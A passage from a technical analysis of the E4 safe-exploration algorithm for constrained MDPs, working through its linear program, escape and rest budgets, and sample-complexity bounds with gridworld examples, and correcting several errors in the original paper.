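Condition 1 is flow conservation. The term 1[s′ = s̄] equals 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others, so the agent can spend time in a state only if it starts there or arrives from another known state. The frequencies exclude time spent in s₀, so they add up to less than 1 if the agent may leave K. For exploration, the agent replaces r̂(s, a) with P̂(s₀ | s, a), the probability of leaving K. In both cases, the agent's policy is to choose action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ_a′ x(s, a′). This formula is undefined in states the agent never visits, and the program does not specify an action there.

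For example, suppose an agent starts at a depot, one step away from a workplace and a rest area. It can stay in either place or move between them. Each step at work earns 1 and costs 0.8, and all other steps earn and cost nothing. With γ = 0.98 and l = 10, the right-hand side of condition 2 is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the agent can spend at most a quarter of its discounted time at work. At that limit, its expected return is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 and its expected cost is exactly 10.

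The program that Bossens and Bishop print omits condition 1 and the factor (1 − γ) in condition 2. Their journal version, Bossens and Bishop (2022), has the same omissions. Anyone who implements the program needs to correct both. Without condition 1, the frequencies may not correspond to any policy, and if a rewarded action has zero cost, the objective can grow without limit. Without the factor (1 − γ), condition 2 compares an average cost per step with a budget for the total cost. In the workplace example, that average can never exceed 0.8, so every policy satisfies a limit of 10. This includes the policy of always working, which has an expected cost of about 39.

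The complete program has no time limit, so it has no truncation error. An agent using it could set the budget at d″ − ε (11 in the example) and still keep the true cost in K within 12.

The program also shows why an agent with one budget needs to randomise in at most one state. For the nine known cells of the gridworld, there are nine flow equations and one cost condition. If a linear program with ten such conditions has an optimal solution, it has one with at most ten non-zero variables. If the agent visits all nine cells, each cell needs at least one non-zero variable, which leaves at most one for a second action in one cell.

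### A limit from one state or from every state

The linear program limits the expected cost only from the starting state. E4's safety theorem is stronger because it requires the expected future cost to stay within d from every state the agent reaches. The workplace example has two optimal policies, only one of which meets this stronger requirement.

Under one policy, the agent chooses at random at the depot. It goes to work with a probability of about 25.5 per cent and otherwise to the rest area, then stays wherever it went. Under the other, the agent always goes to work, but moves to the rest area with a probability of about 6 per cent at each step. From the depot, both policies have an expected return of 12.5 and an expected cost of 10. Once the agent is at work, however, its expected cost is 40 under the first policy, which exceeds the full budget of 25, and about 10.2 under the second.

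At one point, Bossens and Bishop define the best policy as one whose cost stays within l from every state, but their linear program does not enforce this. An agent could check this by computing the cost of its plan from each state the plan can reach, and rejecting the plan if any cost exceeds l.

### How near is near-optimal?

According to E4's main theorem, the agent eventually outputs a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible under the full budget d. But the agent plans with the smaller budget l, and only policies that cost at most l − ε are sure to be available to it. Bossens and Bishop therefore assume that the best policy under l − ε is at most ε worse than the best under d. In their example, the assumption requires that cutting the budget from 25 to 9 lower the best achievable value by no more than 1.

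In the gridworld, the best policy costs at most 5, so a cut from 10 to 5 would lose nothing. The assumption fails badly at the workplace, where each unit of cost earns 1.25. The best policy there earns 31.25 with a budget of 25 but only 11.25 with a budget of 9, a loss of 20 instead of 1. Bossens and Bishop note that safety during exploration does not depend on the assumption. The agent would still keep within its budget, but its final policy could be worth little more than a third of the best one.

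If some policy has zero cost, the relative loss cannot be worse than this with these budgets. The agent could follow the best policy for a budget of 25 with probability 9/25 and the zero-cost policy otherwise. Its expected cost would be at most 9, and since rewards are never negative, it would earn at least 9/25 of the best return.

The same argument works for any tightening of a budget. Let ζ, the Slater constant, be the budget minus the expected cost of the lowest-cost policy. To lower its expected cost by Δ, the agent can switch to the lowest-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ. If no policy has an expected return above G, this reduces the expected return by at most GΔ/ζ. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.98, G is 50. With a budget of 25 and a zero-cost policy available, ζ is 25. The argument then guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if Δ is at most 0.5, but E4 needs a Δ of 16 in the example.

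Other researchers choose the margin to fit the permitted loss. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) sets it at εζ/32 for average rewards, so a problem with little room gets a small margin. A smaller margin requires more accurate estimates, and Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much more data this takes. They gave their algorithm a simulator that can sample any action in any state. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples it needs is

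- SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) if the final policy may exceed the constraint by ε, which is no more than for an MDP without constraints;
- SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) if the final policy must satisfy the constraint exactly.

They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the second case. With γ = 0.98, strict satisfaction takes about four times as many samples as the relaxed version when ζ is 25, but about 2,500 times as many when ζ is 1. ζ does not have to be given in advance, because the algorithm can estimate it to within a factor of two from additional samples.

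*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) obtains a similar result without a simulator. The agent learns by acting, and needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes of H steps each to find a near-optimal policy that satisfies the constraint exactly. This guarantee covers only the final policy, so the agent may violate the constraint while learning, which E4 is designed to prevent.

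Once K covers nearly the whole environment, an E4 agent can estimate how much return it loses by having a smaller budget. The linear program has a companion problem, its dual, in which the variable λ is the additional return that one more unit of budget would bring. Altman proved that the two problems have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. λ never rises as the budget grows, because the best policy uses the budget first where it adds the most return. Raising the budget from 9 to 25 can therefore add at most 16λ to the return, where λ is measured at a budget of 9. In the workplace example, λ is 1.25 and the larger budget can add the full 20. In the gridworld, λ is zero for any budget above the cost of the best policy.

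If a low d″ is too restrictive, Bossens and Bishop suggest raising it to nearly d once most states are known, and only then outputting the exploitation policy. Few unknown states remain by then, so the agent needs less of its budget in reserve. However, the higher limit suits only policies that stay in K, because a policy that used nearly the whole budget there would have almost none left for visiting states outside K.

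Raising d″ does not remove the margin for error either. With d = 25 and ε = 1, E4's rules allow a d″ of at most 24, which gives l = 22. Only policies that cost at most 21 are then sure to pass, so at the workplace the agent could fall up to 5 short of the best return. To come within 1 of it, the agent would have to reduce the error in its cost estimates from 1 to 0.2. The number of visits needed to make a state known grows with the fourth power of 1/ε, so each state would need at least 625 times as many visits.

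## E4 in the unknown states: wandering, escaping and making states known

When E4's exploration policy succeeds, the agent arrives in an unknown state, where it has to wander and then return to K before it incurs too much cost. It has little or no data on the states it may cross on the way back, so Bossens and Bishop make it plan for the worst costs and transitions it cannot rule out.

### Planning the way home

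The agent plans its escape in a third induced problem, the worst-case escape CMDP, M_U. Its states are the unknown states and a terminal state s₀, which here stands for K. An episode ends with no further cost when the agent reaches any known state. Until then, every action has cost c_max, the highest possible mean cost, even if the agent has already tried it and observed no cost.

For the transitions, the agent considers every model in the uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains the models that its data and prior knowledge still allow. An escape policy π is acceptable from an unknown state s if

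max over P in 𝒫 of Ĉ_{P,π}(s) ≤ d′,

where d′ is the escape budget, the amount the agent may spend on one visit to U.

Every step costs the same, so a bad model can do harm only by delaying the agent's return. A stay of n steps costs c_max(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, five steps cost 4.90 and six cost 5.85. In the gridworld, an agent at (10,1) can get home by moving one cell west. The move fails one time in twenty, but the agent's models allow for one failure in ten. If the agent stays where it is when the move fails, escaping costs 1.11 in the worst case and 1.05 at the true failure rate.

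Bossens and Bishop describe the escape policy as returning to K as quickly as possible, but their formal definition of M_U keeps the environment's ordinary rewards and adds none for reaching K. Since rewards are never negative, a policy that maximises reward in M_U may stay in the unknown states until the budget requires it to leave. An implementation should instead choose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. Otherwise the forecast cost of escaping could be close to d′ from the start, which would prevent the agent from wandering.

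If 𝒫 contains the true transitions, the true expected cost of an acceptable policy is at most d′, because it cannot exceed the maximum over 𝒫. Bossens and Bishop's escape lemma also claims, incorrectly, that the policy takes at most T′ steps in U, where T′ is the smallest number of full-cost steps whose total cost reaches d′. Since d′ limits only the average cost, individual runs can take longer. For example, suppose d′ is 5 and γ is 0.99, so that T′ is 6, and the only way out of U has a 19.2 per cent chance of working at each step. The expected cost of escaping is just under 5, yet in 28 per cent of runs the agent is still in U after six steps.

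The error affects their pseudocode, which ends every visit after T′ steps and then starts a policy meant for K. An agent that is still in U then needs to keep following the escape policy until it returns to K. This does not raise the expected cost above d′, because the average already includes visits longer than T′ steps.

### When to stop wandering

The agent begins each visit with balanced wandering. Before each step, it adds what it has spent so far to a forecast of the cost of escaping after one more step. If C(p_t) is the discounted cost of the first t steps of the visit, it switches to the escape policy when

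C(p_t) + γ^t · max over P and a of Σ P(s′ | s_t, a) Ĉ_{P,π}(s′) ≥ d′ − c_max.

The maximum covers every model in 𝒫 and every action the agent might take next. Subtracting c_max from the budget reserves enough for that step.

Suppose d′ is 5, each step costs 1 and the agent can always return to K in two steps. Without discounting, the left-hand side is 2 at the start, 3 after one step of wandering and 4 after two. The agent then turns back and reaches K at a total cost of 4. The rule is slightly cautious here, since a third step of wandering would have brought the total to exactly 5.

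The rule works when transitions are deterministic, but it can fail when they are random. Suppose d′ is 5, γ is 0.99, and the agent is one step from K. Its next wandering step has a 90% chance of leading to a cell that is also one step from K and a 10% chance of leading to a cell twenty steps from K. The forecast discounted number of steps needed to escape is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 18.2 = 2.7, which is below 4, so the agent takes the step.

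If the agent lands in the distant cell, it heads home at once and the visit costs 19.0. If it lands in the nearby cell and further wandering keeps it there, it continues until the visit costs 4.9. The expected cost is 0.1 × 19.0 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 6.3, which is over the budget. The lower cost of landing nearby should have offset the higher cost of landing far away, but the agent wandered for too long.

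Bossens and Bishop's proof relies on each step having a cost of at most c_max. This limits how fast the agent's accumulated cost can grow, but the forecast cost of getting home can jump by much more when the agent lands somewhere remote. A small change repairs the rule. The agent should take another step only if it could still escape within budget from the worst state that step might lead to, instead of from the average one. Every visit then has an expected total cost of at most d′ at the moment the agent turns back, so the overall average is also at most d′. The agent explores less under this rule, and in this example it would go home without wandering at all.

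The pseudocode also counts only the costs the agent has observed, while the lemma assumes a cost of c_max for every step. In the free interior of the gridworld, the agent may observe no costs, so the switch may never happen. In that case, the step limit T′ ends the visit before the agent starts for home. The agent should either count c_max for each step or continue without the step limit until the rule triggers its return.

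### Why the agent rests after each visit

Visits that are each within budget can together exceed it if they follow one another closely. Suppose that the budget is 25, each visit takes 21 steps that cost 1 each, and the agent spends eight free steps in K between visits. With γ = 0.98, a single visit costs about 17.3, but an endless series of them costs about 39.

This is why E4 follows every escape with T low-cost steps in K before the agent explores again. Bossens and Bishop call the policy for these steps a safe return policy, although the agent has already returned to K when the policy starts. From any known state, this policy must keep the agent in K for at least T steps with probability 1 − δ. Its expected undiscounted cost over those steps must be at most d_s − ε.

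Since T is the horizon time, the steps after the rest add at most ε to the discounted cost. The expected cost from the start of a rest is therefore at most d_s, whatever the agent does later. In Bossens and Bishop's numerical example, d_s is 5, ε is 1 and T is 196, so the agent may incur a cost of 4 over 196 steps, which allows one collision in every 49 steps. After a visit of 21 full-cost steps, such a rest and everything that follows it add at most 3.3, for a total of about 20.6.

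Resting also slows learning. In a cycle with eight steps of exploration, 18 of wandering, three of escape and 196 of rest, the agent spends only 8 per cent of its time wandering.

### How much the agent may spend in U

The safety guarantee applies to every state the agent occupies, including the known states it passed through on the way to U. From each of those states, the expected cost of everything that follows, including the visit to U, has to be at most d. The escape budget therefore depends on the cost the agent has recently incurred.

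Take a known state that the agent occupied T_k steps before it entered U, and let C(p) be the discounted cost of those T_k steps. After them comes a visit to U costing at most d′, and then a rest costing at most d_s. The visit lasts at least one step, so the guarantee holds from that state if

C(p) + γ^{T_k} d′ + γ^{T_k + 1} d_s ≤ d.

Solving for the escape budget gives

d′ ≤ (d − C(p))/γ^{T_k} − γ d_s.

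For the unknown state where the visit begins, T_k and C(p) are zero, so the condition becomes d′ ≤ d − γ d_s. The agent calculates the limit for the entry state and for each of its last T steps in K, and uses the smallest.

Looking one step further back leaves the limit unchanged if that step has a cost of (1 − γ)d, raises it if the cost is lower and lowers it if the cost is higher. With γ = 0.98 and d = 25, this threshold is 0.5. A run of steps with costs above 0.5 reduces the cost the agent may incur in U, while a long run of steps with costs below 0.5 lets the limit recover.

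The budget must also be large enough to be useful. The least favourable calculation ignores discounting and looks back to the start of the previous rest. Since then, the agent may have spent d_s − ε on resting and d″ on exploring, and it needs d_s for the next rest. This leaves

d′_min = d − d″ − 2d_s + ε.

Bossens and Bishop require the budget d′_min to be at least (D + 1)c_max, where D is the diameter of the environment. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps between any two states under the best policy for that pair. A budget of this size is enough for one step of wandering and then a return from anywhere. In their example D is 3 and c_max is 1, so d′_min must be at least 4, which gives d″ = 25 − 10 − 4 + 1 = 12.

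The calculation assumes that the agent spends no more than d″ while exploring K, but d″ limits only the average. An exploration policy may incur no cost three times out of four and 30 collisions in a row the fourth time. The cost of those collisions is 22.7, so by the formula the agent would enter U with an escape budget of −0.7. To avoid this, the agent could check its recent costs while still in K and start resting early if they are too high.

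### The example, recalculated

Bossens and Bishop illustrate the formula with γ = 0.98, d = 25, d_s = 5 and a diameter of 3. In the preprint, the agent takes eight steps in K before it enters U, with costs of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 1 and 1. The deduction for the next rest is γ d_s = 4.9. The table gives the discounted cost from each step until the agent enters U and the resulting limit on d′.

| Step | Cost of the step | Steps until U | Discounted cost until U | Limit on d′ |
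|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 4.11 | 19.66 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.19 | 19.07 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.26 | 19.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3.32 | 19.08 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.39 | 18.53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.44 | 19.07 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 19.07 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 19.59 |

The limit for step 4 is (25 − 3.39)/0.98⁴ − 4.9 = 23.43 − 4.9 = 18.53. This is the smallest value in the table and is below the unknown state's own limit of 20.1, so the escape budget is 18.53. T′ is 23 by the lemma's definition, and subtracting the diameter leaves 20 steps of wandering.

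Bossens and Bishop print 17.53, 21 and 18 instead. These figures follow from the same eight costs with two adjustments. The first comes from their advice, just before the example, to subtract ε from the budget when the agent looks back only T steps, to cover anything older. This turns 18.53 into 17.53, but it is unnecessary here because the whole history is only eight steps long.

The other adjustment concerns T′. With a budget of 17.53, the lemma's definition gives 22, but the formula in the pseudocode includes one more term in the sum and gives 21. The pseudocode's number is safer, because 21 full-cost steps cost 17.29, while 22 cost 17.94 and exceed the budget. The same caution applies without the deduction, when the budget is 18.53. Since 23 steps cost 18.58, the agent can take only 22, with 19 for wandering and three for getting home.

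Two other printed figures are wrong. The list of path costs begins 3.29, 3.66, 2.95 and has nine entries, which fits a discount factor of 0.9 and a ninth step with a cost of 1. The number of full-cost steps needed to use up d′_min = 4 is printed as 3, but it should be 5, since four steps cost 3.88 and five cost 4.80. This matters because the theorem requires this number to be at least D + 1 = 4, which the printed value would violate.

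In the journal version, Bossens and Bishop add the ninth cost to the trajectory but don't change the other figures, so the listed path costs are still those for γ = 0.9. With nine costs and γ = 0.98, the limit on d′ is 17.98, or 16.98 after subtracting ε. A budget of 16.98 covers 20 full-cost steps, so the agent could wander for 17 of them, not 18.

### How an unknown state becomes known

When the agent first reaches the corner cell (10,1) in the gridworld, it has no records for any of its five actions. Staying keeps it there and incurs zero cost, while moving south or east causes a collision. Moving north takes it to (10,2), another unknown cell, where it continues to wander. Moving west takes it into K and ends the visit.

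After a few steps, the agent returns to the known row and rests. The counts for (10,1) carry over between visits, so they build up over many cycles. The cell becomes known when the agent has tried every action there m_known times. By then the agent has hit the south and east walls about m_known times each, but the budget and the rests have spread out the collisions.

The pseudocode can add a state to K too early, because it checks only whether the action just taken has reached m_known tries. Under balanced wandering alone, the other actions would be at most one try behind. But the pseudocode also counts escape steps, and the escape step from (10,1) is always west. Suppose each visit to this corner consists of one step of wandering and one step west. Wandering then rotates among the other four actions, and west reaches m_known when each of those has only about a quarter as many tries. The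 agent would then treat a poorly understood cell as known and plan there without a worst-case margin. Adding a state only once its least-tried action reaches m_known avoids this.

When (10,1) joins K, both induced problems change. In M_K, a successful move east from (9,1) used to end the episode and now leads to (10,1). M_K also gains the estimated rewards, costs and transitions for (10,1), and the exit is now the move north from (10,1) to (10,2). In M_U, (10,1) is no longer a state, and a move south from (10,2) now ends the episode because it leads into K.

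Adding a state to K never makes escape harder and may make it easier, because a larger K is never further away. The agent can therefore wander for longer as it learns. In M_K, the addition can raise any fixed policy's expected return and expected cost but can't lower either, because fewer paths end early. A plan that met the budget with the smaller K may exceed it once M_K includes the new state's costs, so the agent has to solve both known-state problems again.

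Late in learning in Bossens and Bishop's gridworld, only a few cells along the north wall remain unknown. The agent has several routes back to K from each of these cells and knows which wall it is facing. It can then make the cells known much faster than it learned the first corner.

### The main theorem

Bossens and Bishop's main theorem has two parts. The first concerns the result of learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, E4 outputs a policy π for a state s such that

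V_π(s) ≥ V_π*(s) − ε and C_π(s) ≤ d,

where π* is the best policy that satisfies the budget. The number of actions and the amount of computation are polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states, 1/(1 − γ), r_max and c_max. The proof follows E3's counting argument, which still works because the escape budget always allows at least one step of balanced wandering per visit.

The second part concerns safety during learning. At any time t, the sequence of policies the agent follows satisfies C(s_t) ≤ d with probability at least

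1 − (UAδ_ψ + δ).

Here U is the number of unknown states, A is the number of actions, and δ_ψ is the probability that the uncertainty set does not contain the true transitions for a given state and action. The term δ covers both errors in the model of K and rests during which the agent leaves K too soon.

The gridworld begins with 91 unknown cells and five actions, which makes 455 state-action pairs. If each pair has a 1 per cent chance of error, the first term is 4.55 and the guarantee is meaningless. Keeping that term below 1 per cent requires an error chance of less than 1 in 45,500 for each pair. This requirement loosens as U shrinks, so it is strictest at the start, when the agent has the least data.

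The probability also refers to a single moment. The proof fixes an arbitrary time t and adds up the probabilities of the errors that could occur from then on. Some errors, such as a wrong uncertainty set, are shared by all cycles, but each rest brings a new risk of leaving K. These risks accumulate, so a user who wants the guarantee to hold for a whole lifetime would need to make the risk per rest much smaller.

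### Every known state needs a place to rest

The theorem assumes that a safe return policy exists from every known state, including each state that joins K later. Knowing a state accurately does not ensure this. Suppose a rover learns all about a patch of hillside where every action makes it slide into unknown ground below. The patch qualifies as known because the rover can predict each slide accurately, but the rover cannot stay there. An escape that ends on the patch counts as a return to K, yet one step later the rover is back in U and has not completed its T low-cost steps.

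A new state may also fail the requirement even if all the old states meet it. It may have a route to an old resting place, but the route must stay within K and its cost must fit within the same small allowance. In the numerical example, the total cost of the whole rest may be at most 4, so a route with five full-cost steps exceeds the allowance even if the resting place itself adds no cost.

In the gridworld, the agent rests by choosing "stay". Whether this keeps it in K long enough depends on what happens when the action fails. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, a rest lasts 461 steps, in which "stay" fails about 23 times. If a failure leaves the agent in place, it remains in K. But Bossens and Bishop also suggest models in which a failed action can land the agent on any cell within a distance of two. From the middle of the known row, four of the nine possible landing cells are unknown. The agent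 would then leave K after about 45 steps on average, so the starting set of nine cells would not satisfy the theorem's assumption.

An implementation can test the assumption before relying on it. Because the model of K is accurate, the agent can use it to search for a policy that stays inside K for T steps within the allowance. Bossens and Bishop suggest a CMDP that gives a reward of 1 in known states and 0 elsewhere. If a known state fails the test, the agent can still use its accurate data on that state, but its escape policy should continue until it reaches a state that passes.

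### Traps and the diameter

The inescapable pit east of (10,1) that defeated E3 would defeat E4 as well. E4's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the diameter is finite. The diameter covers every pair of states, so if the agent can never get from the pit to the known row, the expected number of steps between them is infinite, and so is the diameter.

The same assumption excludes harmless traps. The level hollow in the earlier rover example has no cost, but the rover cannot climb out of it, so the theorem does not apply to any environment that contains such a trap. The assumption even excludes environments with a state that the agent could never reach from K, although such a state poses no danger.

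A finite diameter is necessary but not sufficient. Rearranging the condition on d′_min gives

(D + 1)c_max ≤ d + ε − d″ − 2d_s,

so the agent must be able to pay for D + 1 steps at the maximum cost out of what remains after exploring and resting. In the example, both sides equal 4. If a single action in U might cost 10, the left-hand side would be 40, and the guarantee would be unavailable even if no action ever did cost that much. E4 therefore suits environments in which damage builds up from many small costs. Where one untried action might be ruinous, the agent cannot afford to try it.

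The gridworld does not meet the condition. Opposite corners are 18 moves apart, which takes about 19 steps on average if a failed move leaves the agent in place. The escape budget in Bossens and Bishop's example is 5, enough for five steps. They acknowledge that the diameter is much larger, but argue that the assumption can be relaxed in such an environment because the number of steps needed to return depends on how far the agent has gone. An agent that has taken two steps away from the known row can retrace them, however large the grid is. This argument is reasonable, but it requires knowing in advance that the agent can undo its moves, instead of knowing the diameter.

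A short way home in the real environment is not enough for the agent to plan its escape. The same escape policy must work under every model in the uncertainty set, so the theorem also requires a limit on the worst-transition diameter:

max over s ≠ s′, min over π, max over P in 𝒫 of E[steps from s to s′] ≤ T′ − 1.

The order of the minimum and the maximum matters because the agent has to choose a policy without knowing which transitions are right. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example, two maps each have a short way home, but by different roads. If the wrong road is a dead end that the agent can't leave, no policy is certain to get home on both maps, so the worst-transition diameter is infinite.

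The agent must therefore be able to rule out traps before it first enters U. If even one model in 𝒫 has a pit beside (10,1) that the agent cannot be sure of avoiding, the worst case includes staying in that pit for ever. With γ = 0.98 and c_max = 1, the discounted cost of staying there is 50, twice the budget of 25. No escape policy is then acceptable, even if the real environment has no pit.

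## What E4 costs and what it must be told in advance

Whether an agent can use E4 depends on how many visits make a state known, and on what the agent can rule out about a state it has never visited. Bossens and Bishop report no experiments, so the evidence on both points comes from their formulas.

### The visit count

If rewards and costs are deterministic, the agent needs to observe each of them only once, and only the transition probabilities need repeated sampling. With the constants filled in, Bossens and Bishop then require

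m_known = ½ · A · ln(2/δ) · 144² · (STG/ε)⁴

visits to each state. Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the horizon time, G the largest possible total reward or cost, and δ the permitted chance of failure. For the 10 by 10 gridworld, take γ = 0.99, ε = 1, δ = 0.05, and rewards and costs of at most 1.

1. T = 100 · ln(100), which is about 461.
2. G = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.
3. STG/ε = 100 · 461 · 100, or about 4.6 million. Its fourth power is 4.5 × 10²⁶.
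4. The other factors, ½ · 5 · ln(40) · 144², come to about 191,000.

The product is 8.6 × 10³¹ visits per state. An agent making a billion visits per second to a single cell would need about 200,000 times the age of the universe to make that cell known.

Nearly all of this comes from the fourth power. The simulation lemma requires every transition probability to be accurate to within α = (1/144) · (ε/STG)², and the number of samples grows with 1/α². In the gridworld, α is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Since T and G both grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ), the number of samples grows at least as fast as the eighth power of 1/(1 − γ). Lowering γ to 0.9 in the gridworld reduces it to 5 × 10²². Even a problem with four states, two actions and γ = 0.9 needs about 5 × 10¹⁶ visits per state.

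By comparison, δ has little effect on the count. The formula applies the 5 per cent chance of failure to a single transition probability. Covering all 50,000 at once would multiply the count by only about four.

The same standard applies to the nine cells that the agent knows at the start. The agent cannot have learned them through 10³² visits, so a designer has to supply an almost perfect model of them.

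### Bringing the number down

Bossens and Bishop recommend E4 for small state spaces and propose several ways to reduce the number of visits. One is to begin with a large ε and lower it later. In the gridworld, an ε of 4 gives 8 × 10²⁸ visits. ε cannot go much higher, because it also sets the safety margin. The planning limit d″ − 2ε must be positive and d″ is below the budget of 10, so ε must stay below 5.

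Another proposal is to estimate G from observed trajectories. If the largest observed total were 5 instead of 100, the count would fall by a factor of 160,000. But G has to cover every policy the agent might consider, and a cautious agent has no records of the totals a reckless policy would produce.

A third option is to use Bernstein's inequality, which needs fewer samples when outcomes vary little. For a move that works 95 per cent of the time, it reduces the number of samples by a factor of about five. Bossens and Bishop's printed formula for this case includes the accuracy α twice. For rewards or costs of up to 100 with a variance of 1, they calculate a 24-fold reduction at α = 0.10. Including α only once gives a reduction of about 2,500-fold at the accuracy the theory requires.

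They also point out that the agent may find a good policy before every state is known, and that it could skip some rests. For actions it has already tried in an unknown state, it could replace c_max with the observed average cost plus a margin for error. These changes would speed up learning, but each state would still need as many visits.

Much of the count comes from the method of proof. Lobel and Parr's exact bound lets the model misplace about one part in ten thousand of the probability at each step when γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. A standard result says how much data this takes. After n tries of every action in every state, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimated distributions over next states are within

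ψ = √( (2/n) · ln(SA · 2^S / δ) )

of the true ones in L1 distance. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is twice the share of probability that the model misplaces. In the gridworld the logarithm is 78.5, and a ψ of 0.0002 takes about four billion tries of each action, or 2 × 10¹⁰ visits per state. This is still impractical, but it is smaller than E4's figure by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹.

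Anyone who runs E4 will have to set m_known by hand, at thousands of visits or fewer. The theorem then no longer covers the known states, and the agent has to allow for model error there too.

### Why data cannot make the first visit safe

In the unknown states, the agent plans for the worst model in its uncertainty set. The most common set built from data contains every distribution within L1 distance ψ of the estimate. Two distributions are at most 2 apart, so a set with ψ of 2 or more excludes no distribution. With 100 states and 5 actions, ψ falls below 2 only after the agent has tried an action about 40 times in a state. Until then, the set includes a model in which that action traps the agent in U forever, with a discounted cost of 100 against a budget of 10.

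Forty tries are far from enough for a safe escape. Suppose the agent has an escape budget of 5 and has moved west from (10,1) into K on every one of n tries, but has no data on the other unknown cells. The worst model sends a share ψ/2 of these moves to an untried cell from which the agent never returns. The worst-case cost of going west is then

1 + 0.99 · (ψ/2) · 100,

which drops to 5 only when ψ is about 0.08. That takes about 24,000 tries, all successful. But the agent cannot gather this data safely, because it may not enter U until it has an acceptable escape policy.

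If the designer knows that a move can lead only to the current cell or one of its four neighbours, 2^S in the formula becomes 2⁵, and the set begins to exclude models after seven tries instead of 40. The first six tries still depend entirely on what the designer knew beforehand.

### Priors and expert models

Bossens and Bishop suggest two ways to supply this knowledge. The first is a Bayesian credible region. The designer states a prior belief about the transitions, the agent updates it with data, and the uncertainty set is the smallest L1 ball that contains the true transition probabilities with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ_ψ. The Dirichlet distribution is a convenient prior, and its parameters work like counts of imaginary observations. If a designer enters 95 imaginary successes and 5 failures for a move, the agent starts with an expected success rate of 95 per cent and a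 standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Its uncertainty set is therefore narrow before it moves.

A wrong prior is dangerous for the same reason. If the floor is icy and the move works only half the time, 10 successes in 20 real tries lower the expected success rate only to 87.5 per cent. The safety theorem holds only if the true transitions are in the set, and a posterior probability guarantees this only as far as the prior is right. Because the chances of error add up over every unknown state and action, the chance permitted for each is tiny, so safety depends on the far tail of the prior.

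The second way is to have an expert write down a few models of how actions work. For the gridworld, Bossens and Bishop use five. In the interior model, each move shifts the agent by one cell. The other four describe the walls, where a move towards the wall leaves the agent in place. Every model also allows for moves that fail.

The expert also knows that opposite walls are at least five steps apart, so an agent that has travelled more than five steps east from the south-west corner can no longer be next to the west wall. At (10,1) it uses the models for the south and east walls, and its plan assumes that moving east will certainly cause a collision.

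These models allow a safe first step because they exclude almost every other possibility. None of the five contains a pit, so if there were one east of (10,1), the uncertainty set would not contain the true transitions and the safety guarantee would not apply. The expert therefore has to be right about what kinds of things can happen in places the agent has never seen.

The agent must also know upper limits on the reward and cost of a single step. Bossens and Bishop note that these limits are often available when costs represent a limited resource, such as energy or money, or a physical force such as torque. Together with the safe resting policy and the limit on the diameter, this is a lot to know about an environment before exploring it.

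### Planning the worst-case escape

Finding an escape policy is the easier of E4's robust planning problems. Since every step in U costs c_max, the agent only has to minimise its worst-case discounted time there. Let W(s) be the lowest worst-case cost of getting home from s, with W(s) = 0 in K. Then

W(s) = min over a of [ c_max + γ · max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) W(s′) ].

The agent computes W by robust dynamic programming, starting with any guess and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle. An acceptable escape policy from s exists exactly when W(s) is at most d′.

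The inner maximum over an L1 set is easy to find by moving probability ψ/2 from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one. Suppose a move is estimated to reach K 90 per cent of the time and otherwise a cell with W = 5, so the expected further cost is 0.5. If ψ is 0.2 and the worst cell has W = 20, the worst model shifts 10 per cent of the probability from K to that cell, and the expected further cost rises to 2.5.

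The equation assumes that the sets are (s,a)-rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains how this property lets methods for ordinary MDPs carry over. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that, for a fixed discount factor, an exact algorithm runs in polynomial time if linear inequalities describe the sets. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove the stronger result that, for several types of set, including L1 sets, the number of arithmetic operations does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

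Rectangular sets can be too pessimistic. Suppose two corridors lead home and the agent knows that exactly one is locked. It can get home by trying one and then, if that one is locked, the other. A rectangular set that includes both possibilities also includes the case in which both corridors are locked, so no escape policy is acceptable. Bossens and Bishop acknowledge that enlarging a set to make it rectangular raises the worst-case cost.

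They propose r-rectangular sets as a more efficient alternative. These sets build all the transition distributions from a few shared factors, so they can link different states and actions. But Grand-Clément (2024) proves in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming works in general only for (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. An s-rectangular set is independent across states but may link the actions within a state. With no restriction on the set, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard.

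### Seeking reward under a worst-case constraint

With the m_known that the theory requires, the model of K is accurate enough for E4 to plan there with ordinary linear programming. With a feasible m_known, the agent has to find a rewarding policy whose cost stays within budget under every plausible model. This problem is a robust constrained MDP, which is much harder to solve. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that dynamic programming can handle robustness and linear programming can handle constraints, but neither can handle both.

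An ordinary CMDP has the same best value as the unconstrained problem with the right penalty for each unit of cost. This property, called strong duality, fails in robust problems because the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost.

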